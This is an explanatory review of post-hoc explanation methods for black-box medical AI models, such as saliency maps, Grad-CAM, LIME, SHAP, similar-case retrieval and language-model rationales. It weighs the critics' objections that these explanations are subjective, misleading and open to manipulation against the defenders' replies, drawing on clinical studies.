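# Post-hoc explanations of black-box medical models: subjective reading, misleading output and adversarial manipulation

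## How a trained medical model is explained afterwards

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after the model is trained. In medicine it accompanies a diagnosis or risk score, usually as a colour overlay on an image, a list of numbers for the patient's features, a few similar past cases or a paragraph of text. Hospitals and developers want these explanations because many medical AI models give an answer without reasons.

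The chest X-ray is a standard example. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a frontal radiograph and returns the probability of pneumonia with a heat map, a colour overlay meant to be brightest over the areas that contributed most to the answer. One patient had pneumonia in the lower lobe of the left lung and the upper lobe of the right. The network diagnosed it correctly and, according to the radiologist who wrote the caption, detected the disease in both lobes.

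To test the network's probabilities, Rajpurkar and colleagues had four radiologists label the same 420 radiographs. The network's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive results that were correct with the share of cases it detected, was 0.435, against an average of 0.387 for the radiologists. For the heat maps, they printed only a handful of captioned examples. They did not report how often a map marks the right place or whether the marked place influenced the network's answer.

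### Black boxes and models that people can read

CheXNet has 121 layers. Anyone who has the file can read its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but cannot tell from them why one radiograph scored high and another low. A black-box model is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow by inspecting it. With some black-box models, outsiders also cannot see the weights, because the company that owns the model keeps them private and only returns answers to inputs.

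An inherently interpretable model is simple or structured enough to be its own explanation. A familiar example in cardiology is CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a score that helps doctors decide whether a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, should take blood thinners. *Successes and challenges of artificial intelligence in cardiology* (Vandenberk, Chew et al., 2023) lists its items. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, female sex and an age of 65 to 74 each add one point, while a past stroke and an age of 75 or more each add two. A 76-year-old woman with high blood pressure and none of the other conditions gets two points for age, one for sex and one for blood pressure, so her doctor can explain her total of 4 without a second method.

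Readability comes in degrees, though. Chang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, built a regression model that uses American insurance claims to predict whether a patient will return to hospital or die within 30 days of discharge. The model performed about as well as two black boxes on the same records. Each coefficient has an exact meaning, but there are 3,143 yes-or-no inputs, and the researchers acknowledge that knowing how a prediction comes about does not make it easy to take in. For images, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, find that readable models often lack the capacity for the task. Both may be right, because a claims record is a list of named items, whereas a pixel has no medical meaning on its own.

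Post-hoc methods explain a trained model's output without making the model itself interpretable. Most produce attributions, which are numbers that give each pixel's or feature's share of the output. The methods define that share differently, so a reader can learn different things from their results.

### Heat maps computed from the weights

The simplest attribution for an image is a gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the score $S_c(I)$ that a network gives image $I$ for class $c$, for instance pneumonia. As a function of the pixels this score is hopelessly tangled, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

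$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each entry of the vector $w$ corresponds to one pixel and gives the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network. The heat map, called a saliency map in the paper, shows the absolute value of each entry, $M_{ij} = |w_{ij}|$. For a colour image, it shows the largest absolute value across the three channels at each pixel.

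A gradient saliency map requires the model's weights and shows which pixels would change the score most if they were altered slightly. This sensitivity is easy to confuse with how much each pixel contributes to the score. Because the map shows the gradient's absolute value, a bright pixel may be one that would raise the score or one that would lower it. In practice the maps are speckled and hard to read, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives this noise as the reason for moving from single pixels to a later stage of the network.

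At that later stage the network has turned the image into feature maps. Each is a small grid with high values wherever some learned pattern occurs, and the late ones respond to larger structures while still keeping a rough record of position. CheXNet's pictures come from a method called class activation mapping, which adds up the last feature maps $f_k$, each multiplied by the weight $w_{c,k}$ that connects it to class $c$:

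$$M_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, f_k$$

A network with only two feature maps of two by two cells is enough to see what happens. Let the class weights be 0.5 and 1:

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The top-left and bottom-right corners of the map come out equally hot. A radiograph shows the patient's right side on the left, so these corners roughly match the right upper and left lower lobes, as in the CheXNet patient. The top corner is hot because a strong pattern has a small weight, and the bottom corner is hot because a weak pattern has a large weight, but the finished map doesn't show this difference. It also doesn't show what the patterns were, and either could be inflamed lung or a piece of tubing.

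Class activation mapping works only for networks that average each final feature map and then take one weighted sum. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by getting the weights from gradients. With $y^c$ as the class score before its conversion into a probability, $A^k$ as the $k$-th feature map and $Z$ as its number of cells, the steps are:

1. Compute the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map.
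2. Average the gradients over each map, which gives one weight per map: $\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$.
3. Add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero: $L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$.
4. Enlarge the small grid to the size of the image and lay it on top.

If the two-map network's score is the weighted sum of the two averages, Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap with values a quarter as large. This difference disappears when the software scales its colours to the highest value.

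The third step applies the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the little network had another feature map, with a 3 in the top right corner and a class weight of −1, whatever occurs there would count against pneumonia. The score would drop from 1 to 0.25, but the heat map would stay the same, because the weighted sum in that corner would be negative and the ReLU would set it to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because they wanted only the regions that favour the class, and without it their maps located objects less well. A Grad-CAM map therefore shows where the late layers hold evidence for a diagnosis, but not the evidence against it or the balance between the two.

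The maps are also coarse. In the original paper's networks, the grid was 14 by 14. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the size CheXNet takes, each cell would cover 16 by 16 pixels, and the soft outline on the screen comes from enlarging the grid. The method is still popular. *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025), for example, divides Grad-CAM maps of children's chest X-rays into six lung zones and averages the heat in each, so that clinicians can check both the location and the strength of the signal.

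Grad-CAM, like plain gradients, requires access to the model's weights. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses a gradient-based method with the same limitation. In earlier work, adding a few worked examples to the prompt had improved commercial models' judgements of skin lesions on darker skin and worsened them on lighter skin. Because the commercial models give no access to gradients, the study first confirmed the same behaviour in an open model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, and then explained it in that model. It is not known whether the commercial models behave this way for the same reason.

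### Attributions computed from answers alone

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, makes do with the ability to run the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model to the black box's behaviour around a single case. For a radiograph, software first divides the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, runs the black box on each copy and records the score. Then it fits a linear model to those scores, with one on-off variable per patch, and copies that are close to the original weigh more in the fit. Formally, the explanation of case $x$ is

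$$\xi(x) = \underset{g}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the black box and $g$ is the simple model. An altered copy of the original is $z$, and $z'$ is the string of ones and zeros that records which patches remain in that copy. $D$ measures the copy's distance from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps $g$ short, for instance by limiting it to ten patches. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

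For patient records, the on-off variables are symptoms or findings. In the LIME paper's opening example, a model diagnoses flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The reader learns which items would change the model's answer if removed from this patient's record, as far as a linear approximation can capture this.

LIME sometimes cannot explain a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. No list of image patches can explain that label, because no single patch carries the property. Overall exposure would be the counterpart in a radiograph. A faithful linear explanation also may not exist if the black box is highly non-linear even for cases close to the patient's. Ribeiro and colleagues were fairly unconcerned about the random sampling, arguing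 that the distance weights dampen its noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), by contrast, treats the uncertainty that enters while LIME fits its explanation as something users should not overlook.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a definition of a fair share from game theory. When players earn a payoff together, the amount each one adds can depend on who has already joined. A player's Shapley value is the average of what that player adds over all orders in which the group could assemble. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the features as the players, and the payoff as the difference between the model's output for a given patient and its average output.

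Take an invented flu model with two inputs. Its average output is 10%. For patients with a fever the average is 30%, for patients with a cough 20%, and for a patient with both the model returns 60%. If fever comes first it adds 20 points; if it comes after cough it adds 40. Its Shapley value is the mean, 30. Cough adds 10 or 30, so it gets 20. Base value and shares add up to the output: 10 + 30 + 20 = 60. With more features the formula is

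$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\Big), \qquad v(S) = E\big(f(z)\mid z_S\big)$$

in which $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ runs over the groups that can precede feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the values of the features in $S$ are fixed. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly that group comes first.

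The paper proves that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, this division is the only one that meets three conditions. The shares must sum to the output, an absent feature must get nothing, and a feature must not lose credit when the model changes to depend on it more. LIME, with distance weights chosen by rule of thumb, can fail the first condition. Fitting a line to the four values in the flu example, all weighted equally, again gives fever 30 and cough 20, but the constant is 5, so the total is five points below the model's output. Giving the real patient more weight narrows the gap but does not close it.

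SHAP values and gradients differ even for a linear model. When the features are independent, Lundberg and Lee derive the SHAP value $\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E(x_i))$. A patient whose blood pressure is exactly average therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for it, however large the weight $w_i$, while the gradient is $w_i$ for every patient. Both are correct, but the gradient measures the effect of a small change in blood pressure, while the SHAP value measures how far this patient's blood pressure moves the output from its average.

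Kernel SHAP, the main version that works on any model, needs only the model's outputs and a set of reference patients. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software has to fill the gaps, commonly with values from these patients' records as if the features were independent of each other. Different ways of filling the gaps give different versions of SHAP, with different results. Twenty features already have about a million subsets, so in practice the software tests only a sample of them. Faster versions such as Deep SHAP use the structure of a particular kind of model and need access to its internals.

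### Similar cases and written reasons

A doctor who wants to justify a diagnosis may pull out earlier patients who looked the same. Image retrieval imitates this. A network converts each image $I$ into an embedding $h(I)$, a list of numbers in which images with similar content lie close together. The software stores the embeddings of an archive, computes the one for the new image, and returns the archived cases that are closest, often by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

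$$s(I, I_n) = \frac{h(I)\cdot h(I_n)}{\lVert h(I)\rVert\,\lVert h(I_n)\rVert}$$

*Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models with Quantitative Skin Attributes* (2025) computes the embedding of a skin image by averaging the model's last-layer outputs for its patches, and a user can steer the search for similar cases towards an attribute such as lesion area. The embedding has to come from inside the diagnostic model if the retrieved cases are to reflect how that model represents the image. Cases found with a different network's embedding may be just as useful to look at, but their only connection to the diagnosis is a shared label.

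In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of explanation on lay people and primary care physicians. One kind showed similar images that had the same label as the model's prediction. If a model mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma, this method shows the viewer real melanomas that do resemble the mole.

Written explanations, rationales in ordinary language from a large language model, come about in two ways. In the first, one model makes the diagnosis and another writes the reasons. Xu and colleagues used image classifiers for the diagnoses and gave the predictions to GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, to explain. A language model produces text $t$ word by word (strictly, in word fragments), so the probability of a whole explanation is

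$$p(t \mid I, \hat{y}) = \prod_j p\big(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1},\, I,\, \hat{y}\big)$$

with $\hat{y}$ as the diagnosis to be explained. The classifier enters this formula through $\hat{y}$ and nowhere else. Two classifiers that call the same mole a melanoma, one because of its border and the other because of a ruler at the edge of the photograph, would get explanations from exactly the same distribution. The method therefore needs the answer only, and what the reader gets is the case that a well-read writer could make for that answer on the basis of the picture.

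In the second arrangement, one language model gives both the diagnosis and the reasons. Spitzer (2026) compared formats in which radiologists might receive such output, including step-by-step reasoning and a list of alternative diagnoses. The same weights produce the explanation and the answer, but the explanation does not necessarily describe how they produced the answer.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

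People who praise an explanation may mean that it is faithful or that it is plausible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a person. Both differ from the accuracy of the diagnosis. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as independent of whether the model was correct and whether the explanation is faithful.

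A heat map and a diagnosis can disagree when a model reads chest X-rays. The network in *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) correctly found both pneumonia and pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, in one patient. The map's colours for pneumonia were in the right place, but those for the effusion were not where one would expect them. The Grad-CAM map may have misrepresented the network, or the network may have detected the effusion from something other than the fluid. The map alone is not enough to tell which. *Ensembles of Convolutional Neural Networks models for pediatric pneumonia diagnosis* (2020) describes the reverse case. A heat map marked a sign of consolidation, the dense lung tissue typical of pneumonia, in a child who had it, but the network put the probability of consolidation at only 26.3%. Someone who saw only the map would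 have reached the right diagnosis but misjudged the model's output.

Text explanations can be convincing in the same way. In one case from Xu and colleagues, the classifier called an atypical but benign mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V matched the mole's irregular shape, colour and border to the textbook signs of melanoma. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) evaluated models that write their own reasoning about skin images. The reasoning of two medical models scored close to the maximum for factual correctness whether or not the diagnosis was right. Specificity was a better indicator of a correct diagnosis. MedGemma, one of the two models, averaged above 4 for specificity on hospital cases it got right and just over 1 on those it got wrong.

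An explanation can also be faithful to a model and show that the model relies on a bad reason. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network probably did use these features, since 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The retraining makes the Grad-CAM map credible because it tested a prediction that followed from the map.

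Such checks are rare, and faithfulness is hard to measure without them, because nobody has the true explanation of a black box to compare with. Chang and colleagues got around this by applying SHAP to their own regression model, whose reasoning they could read from its coefficients. The SHAP explanations were inconsistent with that reasoning, which is direct evidence of unfaithfulness, though only for one model and one kind of data. For real black boxes, researchers use indirect measures. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image, recorded how far the score fell, and compared the result with their heat maps. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for an older gradient method. Grad-CAM did better by this measure, but the agreement was still weak. A thesis on language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language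 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports that such indirect measures rest on different assumptions, that their results can vary across tasks and models, and that the problem remains open.

Post-hoc explanations simplify the model, so some loss is unavoidable. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a fully faithful explanation would be a description of the entire model, which people could not read in the first place. Critics and defenders disagree about whether the simplified explanation is good enough for medicine. Critics raise three objections. The first, which several of them made in 2021, is that the explanations are subjective, because a heat map marks a place and leaves the reader to decide what about it mattered. The second is that they are misleading, because an explanation can misdescribe the model and still be trusted. The third is that they are open to manipulation, because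 a small, deliberately computed change to an input, known as an adversarial perturbation, can alter the explanation. Defenders reply that the same tools help developers find faulty models before those models are used on patients, and that clinicians can weigh an imperfect explanation as they weigh other imperfect evidence.

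## The objection that the reader decides what a heat map means

The charge that post-hoc explanations are subjective applies above all to heat maps. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, think current methods are unlikely to fulfil any of the hopes people have for explanations of decisions about an individual patient: that they will make health workers trust AI, show how it reaches its decisions and reduce some kinds of bias. They recommend thorough validation of the models instead and warn against making explainability a condition for clinical use.

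Suppose a network reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray and the heat map is brightest over the lower left lung. That area contains the white patch of an infection, but also part of the heart's border, some ribs and blood vessels, and a grain that depends on the X-ray machine and its settings. Any of these could have raised the pneumonia score. The map shows only the location, so the doctor has to work out which feature mattered. She will probably assume it was the white patch, because she would have used it herself. If the network responded to the grain instead, the map has made her more confident in the diagnosis without good reason.

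The map in this example could mark exactly the pixels that influenced the score and still leave the doctor guessing what it means. The objection therefore depends on whether people use their own reasoning to supply the missing explanation. Borra and colleagues call the result an illusion of interpretability, and see the risk as greatest when the map fits the clinician's intuition.

Ghassemi and colleagues also distinguish an explanation from a justification. Even a complete account of how a model reached its answer would not show that the answer is true. In their reply to the critics, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) acknowledge this distinction and add that this limit applies to all explanations, including those that people give.

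### Ersatz understanding and Rudin's dilemma

A few months earlier, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) had made a related argument in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published in *Science*. Methods such as LIME fit a simple function to the black box's predictions. The reasons drawn from this function may not be the reasons behind a prediction, or even causally related to them. Users feel that they understand the model better when they do not, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

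Babic and colleagues expect users to make the problem worse. People combine an explanation with what they already believe and turn the two into a story, which is called the narrative fallacy. Doctors have often adopted treatments that later proved useless or harmful, and Babic and colleagues see this as a warning about persuasive stories. They also doubt that explanations help to assign blame after a mistake, because a modern system may chain several black boxes together, and an investigator would have to combine a partial, approximate explanation of each.

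Babic and colleagues make an exception for research. Someone who wants to improve a model can approximate it in many ways and treat each approximation as a hypothesis to test. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with their classifier of doctors and nurses when they changed the training pictures to check what they had inferred from the heat map. A doctor treating a patient can't run this kind of test because it requires retraining the network.

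Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, had gone further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), writing that a saliency map explains nothing "except where the network is looking". Hatherley and colleagues quote this line and her argument that post-hoc explanations have to be wrong. Let $f$ be the black box and $g$ a simpler function offered as its explanation. If $g(x) = f(x)$ for every patient $x$, the hospital can use $g$ instead of $f$. If the two differ for some patients, then for those patients $g$ explains an answer that the model did not give.

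The dilemma is sound for explanations of a whole model, but weaker for explanations of one output. Take an invented risk score that depends on blood pressure alone, in per cent:

$$f(x) = 5 + \max(0,\; x - 140)$$

A patient with a pressure of 160 has a risk of 25%. The explanation $g(x) = x - 135$, in which each further point of pressure adds one percentage point of risk, also gives 25% and is exactly right for all patients above 140. For someone at 120 it gives −15%, while the model gives 5%. So $g$ is faithful for the first patient but could never replace $f$. Rudin's argument still raises a practical concern, because with a real black box the doctor does not know where the explanation stops being right.

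She proposes building models that people can read from the start. Babic and colleagues agree with her that such models lose little accuracy when the data are a modest number of meaningful items, such as entries in a medical record. They disagree with her about images and gene sequences, where they think a ban on black boxes could reduce accuracy. For an algorithm that detects irregular heart rhythms from electrocardiograms, they would choose the more accurate black box.

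### Seven radiologists and five heat maps of muscle

Experiments can test whether doctors read their own reasons into heat maps. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) asked seven radiologists with one to nine years of experience to judge heat maps of muscle scans. Distal myopathy is a group of genetic muscle diseases that make affected muscles look abnormally bright on magnetic resonance images (MRI). The diagnostic network classified 94.8% of 1,371 images correctly in cross-validation.

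The model combines a network that takes in the whole image with another that responds to small patches. An attention gate, a layer inside the model, weights each location to strengthen or suppress what the patch network found there. Because the heat maps come from this gate rather than a separate method, they are not post-hoc in the strict sense. But a radiologist sees the same kind of coloured overlay and has to interpret it in the same way.

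A senior radiologist had outlined the diseased muscle on five images. The seven radiologists outlined the same images themselves and commented on the five heat maps. To compare a map with an outline $G$, the researchers calculated the share of the map's total heat that falls inside it, where $R_p$ is the heat at pixel $p$:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}$$

The average overlap with the senior radiologist's outlines was 0.30, and most of that came from one image. Without the fifth map the average drops to 0.17. The scores against the seven radiologists' own outlines vary far more than this average suggests:

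| Heat map | Heat inside the senior radiologist's outline | Heat inside the seven radiologists' outlines, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4% to 25% |
| 2 | 16% | 4% to 26% |
| 3 | 33% | 0% to 58% |
| 4 | 6% | 1% to 12% |
| 5 | 80% | 0% to 84% |

The fifth map is nearly perfect by one radiologist's outline and a complete miss by another's. Part of the spread probably comes from how large an area each radiologist outlines. One radiologist has the highest figure in all five rows, and that person's outlines also strayed furthest outside the senior's, so they were probably large and caught more heat. Another radiologist's outlines were 97% inside the senior's but seem to have covered only about a quarter of the senior's area. Still, competent readers can disagree about whether a heat map is in the right place, even before they consider what the heat means.

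The comments reveal more about how readers interpreted the heat. One radiologist approved of a map because it helped to "identify the healthier part of the muscle" and so to recognise the diseased part. Another complained that a map covered only some of the healthy tissue. Both seem to have thought the colour marked healthy muscle, while the researchers scored the maps by their overlap with diseased muscle. Some found the maps too broad and generic, and others found them incomplete. These comments support the claim that the reader decides what a heat map means. They go further than the X-ray example because these readers did not agree on whether the colour stood for disease or health.

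The study does not support the claim that readers are charitable. None of the seven radiologists agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. One wrote that a map was unreliable because he or she disagreed with what the AI highlighted. Five said they distrusted the model and two said they tended to distrust it, although it was right about 19 times out of 20. As the objection predicts, the radiologists judged the maps by their own reasoning, but they rejected the model when a map did not meet that standard. Since four of the five maps put most of their heat outside the diseased muscle, the radiologists had little opportunity to be falsely reassured.

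Their distrust of the maps was probably deserved. The researchers blurred each image step by step, once from the hottest pixels down and once from the coldest up, and compared how far the network's confidence fell. The difference can range from −1 to 1 and should be well above zero for a good map, but it averaged 0.002. For single images it ranged from about −0.8 to 0.7, so some maps highlighted the pixels that mattered more to the network and others highlighted those that mattered less. SHAP versions of the maps did no better. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also consider that the test may be too crude to detect what individual pixels contribute. Either way, a radiologist could not have told which maps to believe by looking at them.

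### Readers who have no reason of their own

If doctors read into a heat map the sign that they would have used themselves, they should struggle to interpret the map when they know of no such sign. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* comes close to testing this. Its network inferred a patient's sex from an electrocardiogram, which doctors do not know how to do. The physicians who studied the heat maps could not name any clinically meaningful part of the heartbeat that the model consistently reacted to. They had difficulty understanding how the maps came about, and thought that the model reacted to parts of the curve that a doctor would ignore.

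Earlier work had pointed to the downslope of the R-wave, the tall spike in each beat. The new maps, made with the same method, did not consistently highlight it. The researchers suspect that the ten-second recordings spread the heat over too many beats, and suggest averaging each recording into a single beat first. This might produce clearer maps, but they would not show a physician how the downslope differs between men and women. Someone would still have to measure its steepness or timing to find out.

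Together, the two studies suggest that a heat map is hard to understand unless the reader already knows why it highlights a particular area. Heat maps may therefore be of little help to anyone hoping to learn something new from the model.

Other evidence suggests that readers are too generous. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), which Hatherley and colleagues cite among the evidence against their own position, found that explanations with no content can produce about as much self-reported trust as real ones. A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but adds no information, such as a message that a program recommends something because its calculation led to that recommendation. A person who trusts it has supplied the missing reason themselves. The radiologists in the muscle study were more demanding, perhaps because they could compare each map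 with anatomy they knew, while a placebic explanation gives readers nothing to compare.

Readers also want different things from an explanation. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study that used clinical scenarios, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations that name causes and mechanisms. The patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Satisfaction is a weak measure, since a satisfying explanation may misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency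 than about what to do with an output, and their needs depended on their role and the clinical situation. The experts tended to offer technical characteristics and performance figures.

Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, define transparency as a relationship between an algorithm and its users, not a property of the model. On that view, the reader's contribution to the meaning of a heat map is not an objection to using one, because readers contribute to the meaning of every chart and scan. Developers then have to test explanations on the people who will use them, as Abbaspour Onari and colleagues did, and withdraw those that people misread. But user tests measure how people read a map, so they catch a misreading only if someone knows independently what the network used.

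### What the defenders deny

Hatherley and colleagues agree with the critics that post-hoc explanations approximate the model rather than reproduce its reasoning, but argue that such explanations can still be worth having. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement. Doctors rely on such experts every day, so Hatherley and colleagues see a double standard in asking more of a machine.

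A doctor has better grounds for interpreting a colleague's gesture than a heat map. When a colleague points at the lower left lung and says "pneumonia", she assumes that he means the white patch, and she is usually right because they had the same training. She can also ask him. A network has not had that training, and she cannot question it. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues cite the argument that people and AI systems draw on fundamentally different knowledge of the world. If that is correct, the doctor cannot safely make the same assumption about a model.

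The defenders' best evidence is a study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. With heat maps, they were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than with the black box's answers alone. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This result challenges the claim that explanations are unlikely to help with individual patients.

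A heat map may have this effect, even though it shows only a location, because it can discredit an answer more easily than confirm one. If a network reports a lung lesion and the heat lies over the shoulder, the radiologist can discount the report. If the heat lies over the lung, the network may have used the lesion or something next to it. The objection about missing reasons therefore applies in full to maps that look right, but hardly at all to maps that look absurd. If so, how much a map helps depends on how often the model's mistakes come with absurd maps, which will vary between models.

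Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that the wider evidence is mixed. They cite one experiment in which people did worse with explanations than without them, and another in which explanations sometimes increased automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. They call for research into when explanations help. As countermeasures, they suggest that the software show several explanations instead of one, make users wait thirty seconds, or require users to commit to a judgement before they see the model's. These steps may well reduce blind agreement, but a doctor who has thought carefully for thirty seconds still does not know what in the lower left lung raised the score.

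Hatherley and colleagues also claim that explanations can give doctors functional understanding, the ability to predict how the output would change if the input changed. They rely on *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), which found that explanations can improve this ability, and infer that doctors who have it can better judge how much weight to give an output. This argument suits lists of features better than heat maps. LIME can show a doctor that the score would fall if the patient had no headache, but a Grad-CAM map of a lung does not show her how the lung would have to look for the score to fall.

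Lastly, they claim that explanations help clinicians justify decisions. They concede that a post-hoc explanation cannot justify the output itself, and propose combining it with what other philosophers have called institutional explanations, which cover who built the system, how the builders tried to avoid bias and how well the system performs. A doctor could then say that the system is reliable on patients like this one and that the heat map shows nothing suspicious. That is a reasonable defence of a decision, but it rests mostly on the reliability figures.

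Hatherley and colleagues also point out that a good justification need not be the real reason. In their example, a manager turns down a proposal because there is no money for it. This is true and a good reason to refuse, but his real motive is fear for his own position. He would still refuse if the money arrived, so his stated reason doesn't predict what he will do next. A plausible but unfaithful explanation has the same defect, because it may support today's diagnosis but mislead the doctor about the next patient.

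In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) argues that opacity matters only as far as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond its training data or to get good decisions from clinicians and machines together. He compares three strategies and finds models that are interpretable by design more promising than either post-hoc explanations, such as heat maps, or reliabilism, the view that a good track record is enough to justify relying on a model. He therefore sides with Rudin against both Hatherley's group and those who would rely on validation alone.

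For images, interpretable design often means a network that compares parts of a new image with stored examples. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues describe ProtoPNet, which classifies images on the principle that "this looks like that" and is about as accurate as standard networks. The comparison is part of the computation, so the charge of ersatz understanding does not apply. The reader still has some freedom, because if the network matches a patch of lung to a patch from an earlier patient with pneumonia, the doctor has to decide whether the two are alike in density, outline or grain. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) also report, in *To explain or not to explain?*, that people sometimes notice fewer of a model's errors when the model is transparent, possibly because they have too much information to process.

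### Whether validation can do the work instead

Internal validation checks a model on patients whose data the developers held back from training, and external validation checks it on patients from other hospitals. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend both as more direct ways to achieve what people want from explanations. This is convincing for bias, because if a model misses more cancers in women than in men, a table of results by sex will show the gap, while heat maps probably will not. Doctors and patients can't learn the cause of the gap from the table, but they don't need it to know that the model should not be used as it is.

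Validation is less useful when a doctor has to judge a single scan. She can expect the muscle network to make about five mistakes in a hundred scans, but its accuracy does not show whether the scan in front of her is one of them. Explanations are meant to provide that information. Heat maps provided some of it in the lung-lesion experiment and little or none in the muscle study. Pranav Rajpurkar, first author of the CheXNet paper, later sided with the critics. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* quotes him as saying that saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

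Trust is harder to settle. Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to a prescription drug. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug but prescribe it because a regulator approved it and other experts use it. In the Dutch interviews, Mingels and Penders similarly found that clinicians largely leave trust and accountability to institutions. But the clinicians also reported that those institutions gave them limited legal and organisational support when an AI output was uncertain or wrong.

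Amann and colleagues describe a black-box system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of these cases on their own. In a study of past calls, the system found more of them and did so faster, sometimes by minutes. Survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions, so this could have saved lives. A randomised trial then confirmed the system's performance but found no significant difference between dispatchers who received its alerts and those who did not. The dispatchers knew how well the system had performed but still rarely acted on its alerts as they should have.

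Amann and colleagues suggest that the dispatchers lacked trust, partly because an alert came with no indication of which words had triggered it. They also mention the many false alarms. Cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of calls, and when an event is this rare, even an accurate system can raise more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 calls concern a cardiac arrest, and that a system detects 85 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other calls. It would raise 85 correct alerts and 198 false ones. A dispatcher who ignores the alerts may have learned from experience that most are false. An explanation would help only if it made the false alerts recognisable, which the trial did not test.

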